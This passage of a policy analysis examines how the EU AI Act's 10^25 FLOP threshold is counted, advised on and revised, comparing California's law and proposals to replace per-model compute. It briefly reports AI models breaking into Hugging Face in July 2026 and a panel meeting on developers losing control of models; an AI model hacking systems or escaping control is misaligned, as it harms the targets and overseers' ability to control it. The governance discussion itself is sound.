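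The Panel is less independent of the officials it advises. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre run its secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest. The Commission appoints the chair and vice-chair on the members' recommendation. After consulting the chair, it also decides who works on each task, usually a rapporteur to lead the work and two contributors. Members can start work on their own initiative, but the regulation provides pay only for tasks the AI Office has requested.

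If at least three Panel members want a public hearing with companies or other groups, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise one. The Commission must publish the hearing's conclusions. It must also publish the Panel's opinions and recommendations, unless doing so would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or strategic interests of the EU.

#### Requests for information

A rapporteur can ask the AI Office to get a developer's records if at least a third of the Panel's members approve, which is currently 20 of 60. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office weighs this against the developer's interest in secrecy and decides within two weeks of receiving a complete request. If it refuses, it must give the Panel its reasons.

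If the Commission agrees, it can send the developer a formal request. Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see the answer, and only for a limited time, after they have explained how they will protect it. The AI Office can still refuse them access if it foresees a security risk.

These limits protect developers but make the information harder to use in a vote. Only members with a rapporteur's role can ask for records, and it isn't clear whether members who start an investigation on their own initiative would have that role.

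#### Qualified alerts

A qualified alert is a formal warning about a particular model. *Article 90* of the Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, allows the Panel to issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the developer, describe the facts and give the Panel's reasons.

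An alert needs support from a simple majority of all members, which is currently 31 votes. If the alert relies on confidential records, at least 28 of those 31 votes must come from members who have not seen them.

An alert could help with the small distilled model from the earlier example. Its total is only 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so its developer doesn't have to notify the Commission. If members of the Panel saw that the model matched the most advanced ones on public tests, they could prepare an alert because it may belong in the systemic-risk class. They need only a reason to suspect this, so the test results might be enough.

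Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to act on it or close it. It can request documents, start an evaluation or ask the developer to take measures. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model as having systemic risk. The regulation sets no deadline for a designation. If the AI Office acts, a rapporteur and two contributors from the Panel advise on the measures.

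The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses an information request, but not when it closes an alert. That seems the wrong way round, because 31 experts have to support an alert and only 20 have to authorise a request.

The Panel can't use an alert to challenge a counting rule. If it thinks the Commission should count parent models in distillation, it can publish an opinion, but the regulation doesn't oblige the Commission to answer. The Panel therefore has more power over how the Commission treats an individual model than over the rules for all models.

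### The Panel and the Forum up to November 2026

The Panel came too late to help write the guidelines. The European Commission opened the call for members on 16 June 2025 (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). The call closed on 14 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on selection of experts for Scientific Panel*, and the Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026. Epoch AI's trend implies that the training compute of leading models grows about fourfold between the call and the appointments. Seven months before the appointments, Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, called the Panel one of Europe's most influential digital governance bodies.

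The Panel has worked faster since then. On 9 October 2026, it held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models. It also discussed how well people can monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that by the Panel's next regular meeting, on 23 November, it had contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission doesn't say which questions came from the Panel, but the episode shows that the experts can contribute to an urgent investigation within about six weeks.

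At the November meeting, the members discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and social risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Compute isn't on that list, although the Commission names compute measurement as one of the Panel's areas of expertise. The AI Office also invited members to propose topics, so they could still suggest the counting rules. The Commission doesn't mention a qualified alert in its report of the meeting.

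The Advisory Forum has a broader job. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) says the Forum will advise on matters such as technical standards and problems with applying the Act. Its members include small companies and start-ups, and the EU's cybersecurity and fundamental rights agencies have permanent roles. The Forum first met on 19 June 2026.

According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the Forum's members adopted rules of procedure on 16 November and elected two co-chairs, one for commercial views and one for non-commercial views. The AI Office asked members to discuss either AI companions or AI agents as possible subjects for advice. The Panel's chair and vice-chair also attended, and the two bodies discussed how their work could fit together.

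For compute rules, the Forum would be most useful after the Panel has described the options. A start-up on the Forum could say whether it can keep the records a rule requires, and a civil society group could say whether it accepts the risk of missing a dangerous model. The Panel's experts can estimate that risk, but they have no special authority to decide how much of it the public should bear.

### The Montreal Protocol's technology panel

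The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, relies on a similar cycle. Since 1990, its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel has advised member governments on whether industries can replace these chemicals. The governments put questions to the panel in formal decisions at their annual meetings, and it usually reports in time for a later meeting. Under its terms of reference, the panel should provide technical and economic information but not recommend policy, which is close to Pielke's idea of widening or clarifying the options.

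Some of the panel's work resembles deciding which computation counts. The treaty's limits on production exclude chemicals that a factory uses up entirely in making other chemicals, and chemicals destroyed with an approved technology. The panel assesses whether a destruction technology works well enough, and the governments decide whether to approve it.

The panel has also tested the rules on individual cases. When governments banned most uses of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), some asthma patients still depended on inhalers that contained them. A country that wanted an exemption had to say how much CFC it needed and why. One of the panel's committees checked whether alternatives were available and recommended an amount, and the governments then decided. Both sides learned from these yearly reviews where substitutes worked and where they were still missing.

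The treaty also requires governments to assess its controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. Governments can then tighten the schedule for a chemical it already covers without each country having to ratify the change. The experts therefore know that their report will reach people who must consider it and can act on it.

The EU's Scientific Panel could use the same working method for compute. The Commission would send the Panel a dated question about one counting rule, the Panel would return options and test results, and the Commission would publish a reasoned decision before a fixed deadline. The current regulation already allows the Commission to give the Panel this task. The deadline and the reasoned decision would be new commitments, but the Commission could make them before the Act is amended.

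The treaty panel's membership would be harder to copy. Many of its experts have come from industry, because the people who make refrigerators or inhalers know what it takes to redesign them. The treaty panel manages the resulting conflicts of interest through disclosure and rules on when members must stand aside, whereas the EU excludes employees of AI providers from its Scientific Panel. This exclusion makes it easier for the public to trust the Scientific Panel, but its members need another way to learn how large training runs work.

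Companies could often test a substitute for CFCs without revealing much to competitors, but an engineer who explains how a leading AI model was trained may give away methods that cost the company billions of dollars to develop. Even if the EU allowed such engineers to join the Panel, their employers might not let them say much in front of competitors. Confidential trials with one company at a time, run by the AI Office with a few Panel members, would probably produce better information.

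## Revising the rule when the technology changes

EU legislators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, and it has not changed since. The training compute of leading models has been growing about 4.2-fold a year, or 74-fold over three years. Developers have also changed how they train models, so the same amount of compute can now produce a much more capable model. A regulator has to notice when such changes have undermined the rule, and then decide whether to change the threshold, the rules for counting compute, or the measure itself.

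### Signs that a threshold has stopped working

A threshold may be too low if evaluations consistently find little risk in the models above it, and Erben and colleagues suggest raising it in that case. The regulator's workload is a less reliable sign, because an overloaded office may need more staff rather than a higher threshold. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the Commission gained its new powers in August. If the median forecast of 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 is right, that is about two models for each employee.

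The regulator can check whether the threshold misses capable models by giving the same tests to models above and below it. It can also count how often it has to designate a model individually. A single designation shows that this procedure works, but a dozen in a year would mean that the threshold was no longer identifying many of the models the rule should cover.

Developers may also change their methods to stay below the threshold. Suppose twelve models have totals between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and only two fall between 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25. Engineers have no technical reason to stop just below 10^25, so the cluster would suggest that companies were limiting training compute to stay under the threshold, or choosing assumptions that put their estimates under it. The AI Office could look for this pattern because it can also request compute figures for models below the threshold.

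An increase in distillation is harder to interpret. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the parent model, so distillation is an easy way to keep a model's total low. But developers also distil because small models are faster and cheaper to run.

A compute threshold can catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones at the same time. Suppose an older model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the student model from the earlier example, trained with 5 × 10^24, scores higher on tests of dangerous abilities. Any threshold low enough to include the student would also include the older model, so changing the number can't fix both mistakes.

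### Why training compute predicts capability less well

When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to a 2025 analysis that Epoch AI wrote with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. More compute usually meant a larger model trained on more data, and such models were usually better. The analysis gives three reasons this relationship has weakened: some kinds of training improve a model much more per operation than others, developers use a lot of compute that the usual totals leave out, and a model's abilities in use depend on more than its training.

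#### Reinforcement learning

The best-known example of the first issue is reasoning training, which uses methods such as reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 50% on the hardest competition problems in the MATH dataset. The reasoning model o1, at its highest setting, scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o, and that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Spending the same compute on more pre-training would have barely changed the scores.

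If training GPT-4o took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, training o1 took at most about 4.2 × 10^25. Any threshold that treats them differently would have to fall within that gap, which is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of training, because o1 also uses much more compute each time it answers a question. A single training run of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, allows a cleaner comparison. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 10% at the start of reinforcement learning to 71% after 8,000 steps, and this training took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Mathematics is a favourable case because software can check the answers automatically, so these results don't show that a model would improve as much at planning a cyberattack.

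Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Starting from a tenth of pre-training compute, reasoning training would catch up in about four to seven months. It couldn't keep growing that fast afterwards, because it would already be using a large share of the available chips. Two models with the same total training compute could then divide it very differently between pre-training and reasoning training, and the total alone wouldn't show which model was more capable.

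#### Distillation, synthetic data and reward models

DistilBERT, an early language model distilled from BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and took about 3% of the compute to train. At that ratio, a model distilled from one trained with 10^26 FLOP would need only 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold. DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards, so the ratio may not hold for modern models, but large developers use the same approach. Meta used a much larger model, Behemoth, to help train the smaller Llama 4 models.

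Generating synthetic data can also take substantial compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about 25% as much as pre-training, though phi-4 is an extreme case because it relied so heavily on such data. The EU's rules would count this compute if the data is private, whereas Executive Order 14110 didn't.

Counting all the operations still wouldn't show how useful the data is. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used AI models to create practice environments for post-training, including the tools, the tasks and the rules for grading them. A model may need few operations to write a good task, but another model can practise on that task thousands of times. Reward models raise the same problem. OpenAI researchers partly credited them for the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train them.

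#### Computation after training

A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to generate a token, so a 500-token answer takes about 10^14 FLOP. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about a hundred times as much compute and may be much better, but the model's training compute is the same.

Erben and colleagues consider the computation a model uses to produce answers outside the scope of a threshold for developers, because they expect the companies that use the model to decide how much it uses. That reason is weaker for models like o1, since the developer trains the model to reason at length and offers settings that control how long it reasons. Tools can also make a model more capable without further training. In Epoch AI's comparison, OpenAI's o3 did substantially better with tools than without them.

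#### More efficient training

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Epoch AI points out that if these improvements affected only pre-training, policymakers could allow for them by updating the threshold from time to time. It considers the change in training methods a bigger problem, because nobody yet understands how the different stages of training contribute to capability or how they interact.

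The most recent evidence is Sam McCandlish's statement that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. That figure includes post-training, so uncounted reinforcement learning can't explain it. The statement doesn't include totals for individual models, but it comes first-hand from a leading developer.

### The defence of compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker made many of these objections in 2024, before o1 appeared. She argued that small models often outperformed larger ones, that thresholds ignored data quality and better training techniques, and that fixed numbers would soon be out of date. Erben and colleagues answered that the Commission can designate a capable small model individually, and that regulators can adjust the threshold as training improves. Both answers are much less persuasive if the regulator leaves the threshold unchanged for years and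 has no staff to look for capable small models.

Hooker was right that the relationship between compute and capability would weaken, but a compute threshold used as a first filter only needs to include the models that deserve a closer look, not predict their test scores. Epoch AI expects new capabilities to keep appearing mainly in the models that use the most compute. A very capable distilled model has usually been trained on the outputs of a larger one, so a rule that covers the larger model gives the regulator some warning about the smaller one. This works only if the developer has to report larger models that it never releases.

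The defence has few independent sources. Alexander Erben and Jaime Sevilla, who co-wrote the JRC study, gave feedback on the 2025 analysis. Policy writers at Google DeepMind helped produce that analysis, and Google DeepMind's parent company has to follow these rules.

Erben and colleagues also say their argument would fail if developers stopped training larger base models and instead kept improving old ones with post-training that uses little compute. Training compute would then barely rise as capabilities advanced, and a much lower threshold would cover many models without singling out the most capable. In 2025 they saw no sign of this shift and counted 31 large computing clusters under construction. The step from GPT-4o to o1 looks like an instance of it, but one model isn't enough to show that the industry has changed direction.

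They were more worried that efficiency would improve faster than compute grew, which fits McCandlish's account better. The regulator might then have to lower the threshold and add a date, so that the rule covered efficient new models but not older ones trained with the same compute. For example, it could apply a threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP only to models trained after 1 January 2027.

### Choosing what to change

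| What to change | When it helps | What it doesn't solve | Route in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number | Most developers' training becomes more efficient, or too many models exceed the threshold | Some small models are more capable than larger ones | Delegated act |
| The counting rules | Developers move important computation into excluded categories | Some operations improve a model more than others | Revised guidelines, within the wording of the Act |
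| The measure | Compute no longer separates the models that matter from the rest | A finished model may be needed before anyone can test it | Delegated act for additional benchmarks and indicators; probably new legislation to replace compute |

The regulator has to know what the threshold is for before changing the number. Suppose the threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP and training becomes three times as efficient each year. After two years, a threshold meant to capture a fixed level of ability would fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. One meant to follow the largest models would rise with their compute to about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, about 160 times as high.

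The AI Act compares models with the most advanced ones, which is a reason to choose the higher number. But the most advanced models aren't necessarily the largest, so this reason isn't conclusive.

Changing the counting rules can affect as many models as changing the threshold. For example, counting the compute used to train parent models would multiply the total for the student model in the earlier example by about a hundred. Before adopting a new counting rule, the regulator should estimate how many more models it would cover, even if the change looks purely technical.

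A regulator could also give more weight to operations that improve a model more. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 10^24 for reinforcement learning, for an unweighted total of 9 × 10^24. Counting each reinforcement learning operation twice raises the total to exactly 10^25, and counting it three times raises the total to 1.1 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold. Nobody can say which weight is right, because the benefit of reinforcement learning probably depends on the base model and the reward model. A weighted total is also not simply an amount of computation, so the Commission would have difficulty introducing it through guidelines.

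Erben and colleagues warn that each definition encourages developers to find designs that follow its wording but avoid its purpose. A regulator that writes a new rule for every technique could spend all its time on revisions. A broad principle with a few examples is easier to maintain, though companies may disagree about how it applies to a new technique.

### Legal routes in the EU

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art", for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission can also use delegated acts to supplement the Act's benchmarks and indicators. According to the Act's preamble, the threshold should change over time and be supplemented with measures of capability.

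The instruction requires the Commission to act when a change is necessary, but it sets no deadline and lets the Commission judge when that is. The Commission can therefore wait a long time before deciding that it must act.

Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the delegated act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either can block the act within three months or extend that period by another three, but neither can rewrite it. This procedure is much quicker than amending the law itself, and the waiting period gives developers some warning.

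The Commission can revise its guidelines without this procedure, and the guidelines include a section on review. A revision could settle whether rejected datasets count, how to treat parent models, or whether 10^23 FLOP is still a sensible indication that a model is general-purpose. It couldn't change the 10^25 threshold, and it couldn't exclude all synthetic data without contradicting the preamble.

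This makes the guidelines the better place for details that change quickly. But they don't bind the courts, so a company could follow the Commission's counting rules and still face a judge who reads "cumulative" differently.

### What has happened to the 10^25 threshold since 2025

In the summer of 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported an update. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September at a meeting of the AI Board, where their representatives coordinate work on the Act.

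Governments and experts had different reasons for wanting to change the threshold. A government concerned about costs may want a higher threshold even if the models between the old one and the new one are dangerous. Erben and colleagues based their advice on the models' probable risk and the regulator's capacity. Evidence about the models could therefore change the experts' minds without affecting the governments' argument about costs.

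The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its plans to simplify the EU's digital laws. This made sense because the Commission could change the threshold by itself through a delegated act, while the simplification required approval by Parliament and the Council.

By February 2026, the Commission had made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to an internal note seen by the news service MLex and reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Its first priority was procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, including fines. The Commission gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, although it was unclear whether this ruled out a decision in 2026.

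That order makes a good revision harder. If compute has become a weaker guide to capability, the regulator needs better criteria for finding capable models below the threshold. Those criteria matter even more if the regulator raises the threshold, because more models will then fall below it.

In April, the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. In July, Parliament and the Council amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which simplifies its implementation. At the end of August, the Center for Data Innovation still gave 10^25 FLOP as the European threshold. By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no delegated act to change it.

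McCandlish's statement has since weakened the argument for a higher threshold. The Commission could still designate the Claude models that a threshold of 10^26 would leave out, but it would have to assess each one first. Keeping 10^25 avoids that work but covers more models that are old and probably harmless. One compromise would be to keep the threshold at 10^25 and make it easier for developers of older models to show that those models belong outside the class.

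### California's yearly assessment

California requires its Department of Technology to review the rule every year, with the first assessment due by 1 January 2027. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must consider whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It can therefore recommend changes to the 10^26 threshold, the list of training activities that count, and the $500 million revenue test.

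The law lists what the department has to take into account:

- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, with alignment to a federal definition where that suits the purposes of California's law
- views from academics, industry, the open-source community and public bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or release that the rules will apply
- how simple the test is
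- whether outsiders can check the result

Heim and Koessler rate training compute above capability tests on the last three. The law addresses accuracy through its general instruction that the definitions should reflect technology and scientific literature, but it doesn't specify how the department should weigh accuracy against simplicity.

The department accepted comments until 1 June 2026. It told respondents not to include confidential information and warned them that it might publish their answers under their names. Publishing answers makes the consultation more transparent, but developers are unlikely to have revealed how much compute they used for individual models. The department may need another source to learn how many models fall just below 10^26.

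The department had published no recommendations by early December. In November, its parent agency, the state's Government Operations Agency, released a different report. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes that report as the result of an executive order and advice from four outside experts. The report recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development, and power for the state to order an emergency shutdown. If standards applied to every company, the definition of a frontier model would matter less, though the state would still need to decide which developers require the most scrutiny.

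The department can recommend changes to the definitions, but only the legislature can make them. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that nothing guarantees the thresholds will keep pace with new training methods. A law passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, a year after the first assessment is due. At recent rates, the compute used to train leading models would grow about fourfold in that year.

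California requires a yearly assessment but can't act on the advice quickly. The Commission can change its number fairly quickly, but it has no deadline for deciding whether to. A better arrangement would combine the yearly assessment with the power to change the number, and require officials to publish a decision even when they leave the rule as it is.

### How often to change the rule

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's law, describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who respond too early may lock in an ineffective rule, but waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed to serious risks. Regular revision reduces the harm from responding too early, but it also makes the rule harder for companies to plan for.

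Suppose a company begins a four-month training run that will take 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the Commission lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^24 in the second month, the company needs safety evaluations and stronger security that it hasn't budgeted for. If the Commission raises the threshold instead, a company in mid-run may have spent money unnecessarily, but it doesn't have to do anything new.

A higher threshold can take effect quickly, but companies need notice before a lower one applies. Since large training runs last two to six months, six months' notice would let most companies finish the runs they had begun. In the EU, the Commission could designate an especially dangerous model during that period instead of waiting for the lower threshold to apply.

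Erben and colleagues suggest several ways to limit surprises, such as a minimum period between changes and an emergency procedure for sudden breakthroughs. In their summary they recommend reviews twice a year, but later in the study they tentatively prefer continuous assessment by a permanent body. The two proposals are compatible if the body watches developments all year and normally changes the threshold only on set dates.

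They would also avoid lowering the threshold merely because an ability has become cheap to reproduce. A lower threshold could cover many older models, so they would lower it only as a last resort, after trying other regulatory tools. This seems reasonable for abilities that society has learned to handle, but less convincing for help with biological weapons, where cheaper access may itself be the danger.

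Predictability matters more in the EU because systemic risk, the concept behind the compute threshold, is so vague. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act makes it a flexible but uncertain legal category. Replacing the threshold with a general capability test might classify models more accurately but leave developers unsure which duties they have.

### Proposals to replace compute per model

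The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation define frontier models. The agency would consult companies, base its definition on the capabilities that could cause the harms named in the law, and update it regularly. Two models with the same dangerous abilities would then come under the same rules, even if one was trained with a tenth as much compute as the other.

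The agency would have to define "capabilities" in a way that companies can test. For cyberattacks, it might choose a set of tasks, a passing score, the tools a model may use and the amount of computation allowed for each attempt. Changing any of these could change the result. Companies could train models to fail the tasks if the agency published them, but couldn't work out for themselves whether the law applied if it kept them secret.

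Nobody can test a model before training it, so the agency could keep a compute threshold for early notification and use test results to decide the remaining duties. That would be close to the filter Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, except that a technical agency could update the tests without waiting for Congress.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose measuring how a company uses all its chips. They aim to verify that companies have slowed the development of more capable AI, but their method also avoids having to assign each operation to a particular model.

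A company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, which data it used and how many chip-hours it took. It would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI systems and human reviewers would separate work that makes models more capable from other work, such as serving customers. Capability work would include experiments, data generation, training and the company's own use of models to support them. The company would publish each category's share of chip-hours, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classified as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor would check the results.

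In one of their invented examples, capabilities research takes 64% of the company's compute and serving customers takes 19%. If the company had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, the research would use about 21.5 million chip-hours in two weeks, or roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is three times the European threshold, yet the company might not have trained any model above it. The compute could have gone to failed experiments, reward models and synthetic data for several smaller models.

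The method would therefore reveal much of the computation that per-model totals leave out. But it would require far more detailed records, and capabilities research is hard to distinguish from other work. For example, research on making a model follow instructions may make it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen count work with both effects as capabilities research, but acknowledge many borderline cases.

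Companies would have reasons to classify work generously or move it to outside computers. Dean and Larsen consider their basic version too weak to verify a slowdown given those incentives. They estimate that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the company with 100,000 H100s could still misclassify about 2 million chip-hours every two weeks.

Regulators can't tell which of a company's models is dangerous from how the company divides its compute. The company in the example would publish the same shares whether it used 64% of its compute on ten harmless models or on one that can break into banks. Regulators would still need test results, or each model's own compute, to decide which model to examine first.

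## What makes the exchange hard to run

### Information that only developers have

Experts can't advise well on a compute rule without training records, and developers publish very few. When Erben and colleagues wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, had recently released reasoning models, but only DeepSeek had explained in detail how it trained them. The experts therefore had to rely on limited data and informal conversations with companies' employees. Policymakers could have solved some of the study's open problems by clarifying their goals, but others required technical details that only the companies had.

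This kind of information also goes out of date quickly. The experts thought they would probably have given different advice a year earlier, and many legislatures need longer than a year to turn advice into law.

Policy debates can go a long way without basic data. In the American dispute over the 10^25 threshold, David Sacks had been attacking the threshold for weeks before Sam McCandlish disclosed how little compute most of the year's Claude models had taken. On LessWrong, backslashN called this "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that depend on verifying compute. One such plan assumed that inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to use the latest algorithms. If capable models need less compute than the plan's designers thought, inspectors would have to monitor many more clusters.

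Companies have started to disclose more information voluntarily. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pre-training loss since GPT-3.5, and Kaplan, who noted that laboratories rarely share such data, replied with Anthropic's. The Anthropic charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the release. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on how the company divides its compute among kinds of work. But none of these disclosures gives the training compute of a particular model, and a company that discloses voluntarily can withhold a figure that would hurt it.

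Casper and colleagues suggest using costs to fill some of the gaps. A developer that buys synthetic data may not know how much compute the seller used, but it has an invoice that an auditor can check. Casper and colleagues would therefore set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that an auditor can use each to check for errors or fraud in the other. This works less well when a company generates the data itself, because it has no invoice and decides how to divide its costs among its models.

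### Experts who work for the companies

The people who know the most about large training runs usually work for the companies the rule will regulate. In 2025, Casper and colleagues knew of only two public guides to counting compute. One was an unfinished draft from the AI Office, and the other came from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large AI developers.

The gaps in the Forum's guide are a bigger concern than its rules. Casper and colleagues consider the lack of a rule for distillation the most important loophole. The omission may not be deliberate, since engineers tend to write about problems they meet at work, and they are unlikely to meet one in a gap that lowers their company's compute total.

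Companies also draft laws, and two did so in 2026. Anthropic wrote a draft bill, and OpenAI published a federal framework. According to an annotated reading by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI's framework would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, stop states from making their own, and strengthen the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Legislators may find such a draft useful, especially since three states had already passed or were passing the laws it builds on. But a company that writes the first draft also decides which questions everyone else debates.

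Industry can also change a bill after legislators have written it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after technology companies lobbied them. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) explains that the law didn't cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53 and the broader bill that the governor had vetoed, called this a mistake. Lobbying may not fully explain the changes, because legislators also needed a bill that the governor would sign.

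Regulators would lose good evidence if they excluded everyone with an interest in the outcome. Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) appeared on the website of Cohere, which trains its own models and could benefit from lighter rules, but its warning that compute would become a weaker guide to capability was right. McCandlish's figure also comes from a company with a stake in the rules, and no outsider could have supplied it.

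In a law article on private technical standards, Mueller (2026) argues that they draw on more expertise than traditional regulation and adapt faster. Mueller accepts that they are not binding and that industry can capture them, but expects good institutional design and government support to keep these problems manageable. On compute counting, the Forum published its guide a year before the Commission published its annex, which supports the claim about speed. But the guide left out the question that mattered most to companies with very large models, which supports the concern about capture.

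A regulator can reduce the conflict by asking insiders only for facts, checking those facts against another company's records, and making the decision itself.

Outside experts have interests as well. Casper's paper has three authors. Two had fellowships from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, and the third worked there. Its acknowledgments list Alexander Erben and Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the JRC study. So few people work on compute accounting that a regulator that consults two teams may get fewer independent opinions than it expects.

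### Advice and enforcement out of step

| Date | Law and guidelines | Expert advice | Duties and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Legislators agree on 10^25 FLOP | The JRC begins an internal study with two outside experts | |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | | |
| September 2024 | | The JRC's pool of 15 experts starts work | |
| April–May 2025 | Consultation on the draft guidelines | The pool comments on the draft | |
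| June 2025 | | The pool's work ends; the call for the Scientific Panel opens | |
| July 2025 | The Commission adopts the guidelines | | |
| August 2025 | | | Duties begin |
| June 2026 | | The Commission appoints the Scientific Panel | |
| August 2026 | | | Fines become possible; first formal requests for information |

Nineteen months passed between the agreement on the compute threshold and the guidelines on how to count training compute. At recent rates, the training compute of leading models grows about tenfold in that time. The guidelines came out two weeks before developers' duties began.

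The technology also changed during the work. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, the same month the JRC's pool started. The experts had to explain how to count a kind of training that had barely come up in the negotiations on the Act, and most companies kept its details secret.

The JRC's pool eased the timing problem by supplying advice before the permanent panel existed, but it stopped almost a year before the Commission appointed the Panel. In between, the duties took effect and developers began applying the counting rules. Outside experts could have learned the most from developers' questions during those months.

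American states have a similar problem with auditors. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of the largest developers from January 2028. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), California has passed a law that sets independence standards for AI auditors and requires them to register, but the register doesn't start until 2029. The first Illinois audits will therefore take place before California's register exists, even if the same firms work in both states.

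A governor can get advice much faster than a legislature can. California's executive order of 18 September 2026 gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend policies on independent checks, embedded auditors and emergency shutdown. Two months is enough time to collect existing ideas but not to make new measurements. Most of the resulting recommendations still need a law to take effect.

### Too few people

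The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, as Stan reported. A recent outside assessment gives an idea of how much they can do. From August to October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work, which included about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on subjects such as training compute, took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks.

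That is about 28 weeks of one person's work to examine one question at one company. If all 36 people in the EU's unit worked 44 weeks a year and did nothing else, they could complete nearly 60 such assessments. That would cover about 14 developers if each were assessed for four kinds of risk. The real number is much lower, because the unit also has to read notifications, follow up incidents and answer companies' questions. METR's staff also already knew the subject well, so the unit may need longer for each assessment.

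The Scientific Panel adds knowledge but little working time, because its members are part-time. People who try to influence legislation are also in short supply. Moses reports one researcher's estimate that only about 15 full-time workers across all the groups involved deal with AI safety in California's legislature.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate competently if that becomes necessary. This would spare a small office from enforcing rules it can't check. But officials learn a lot from handling real cases, and without legal powers they see only the cases that companies volunteer. A light duty to report compute would give them practice.

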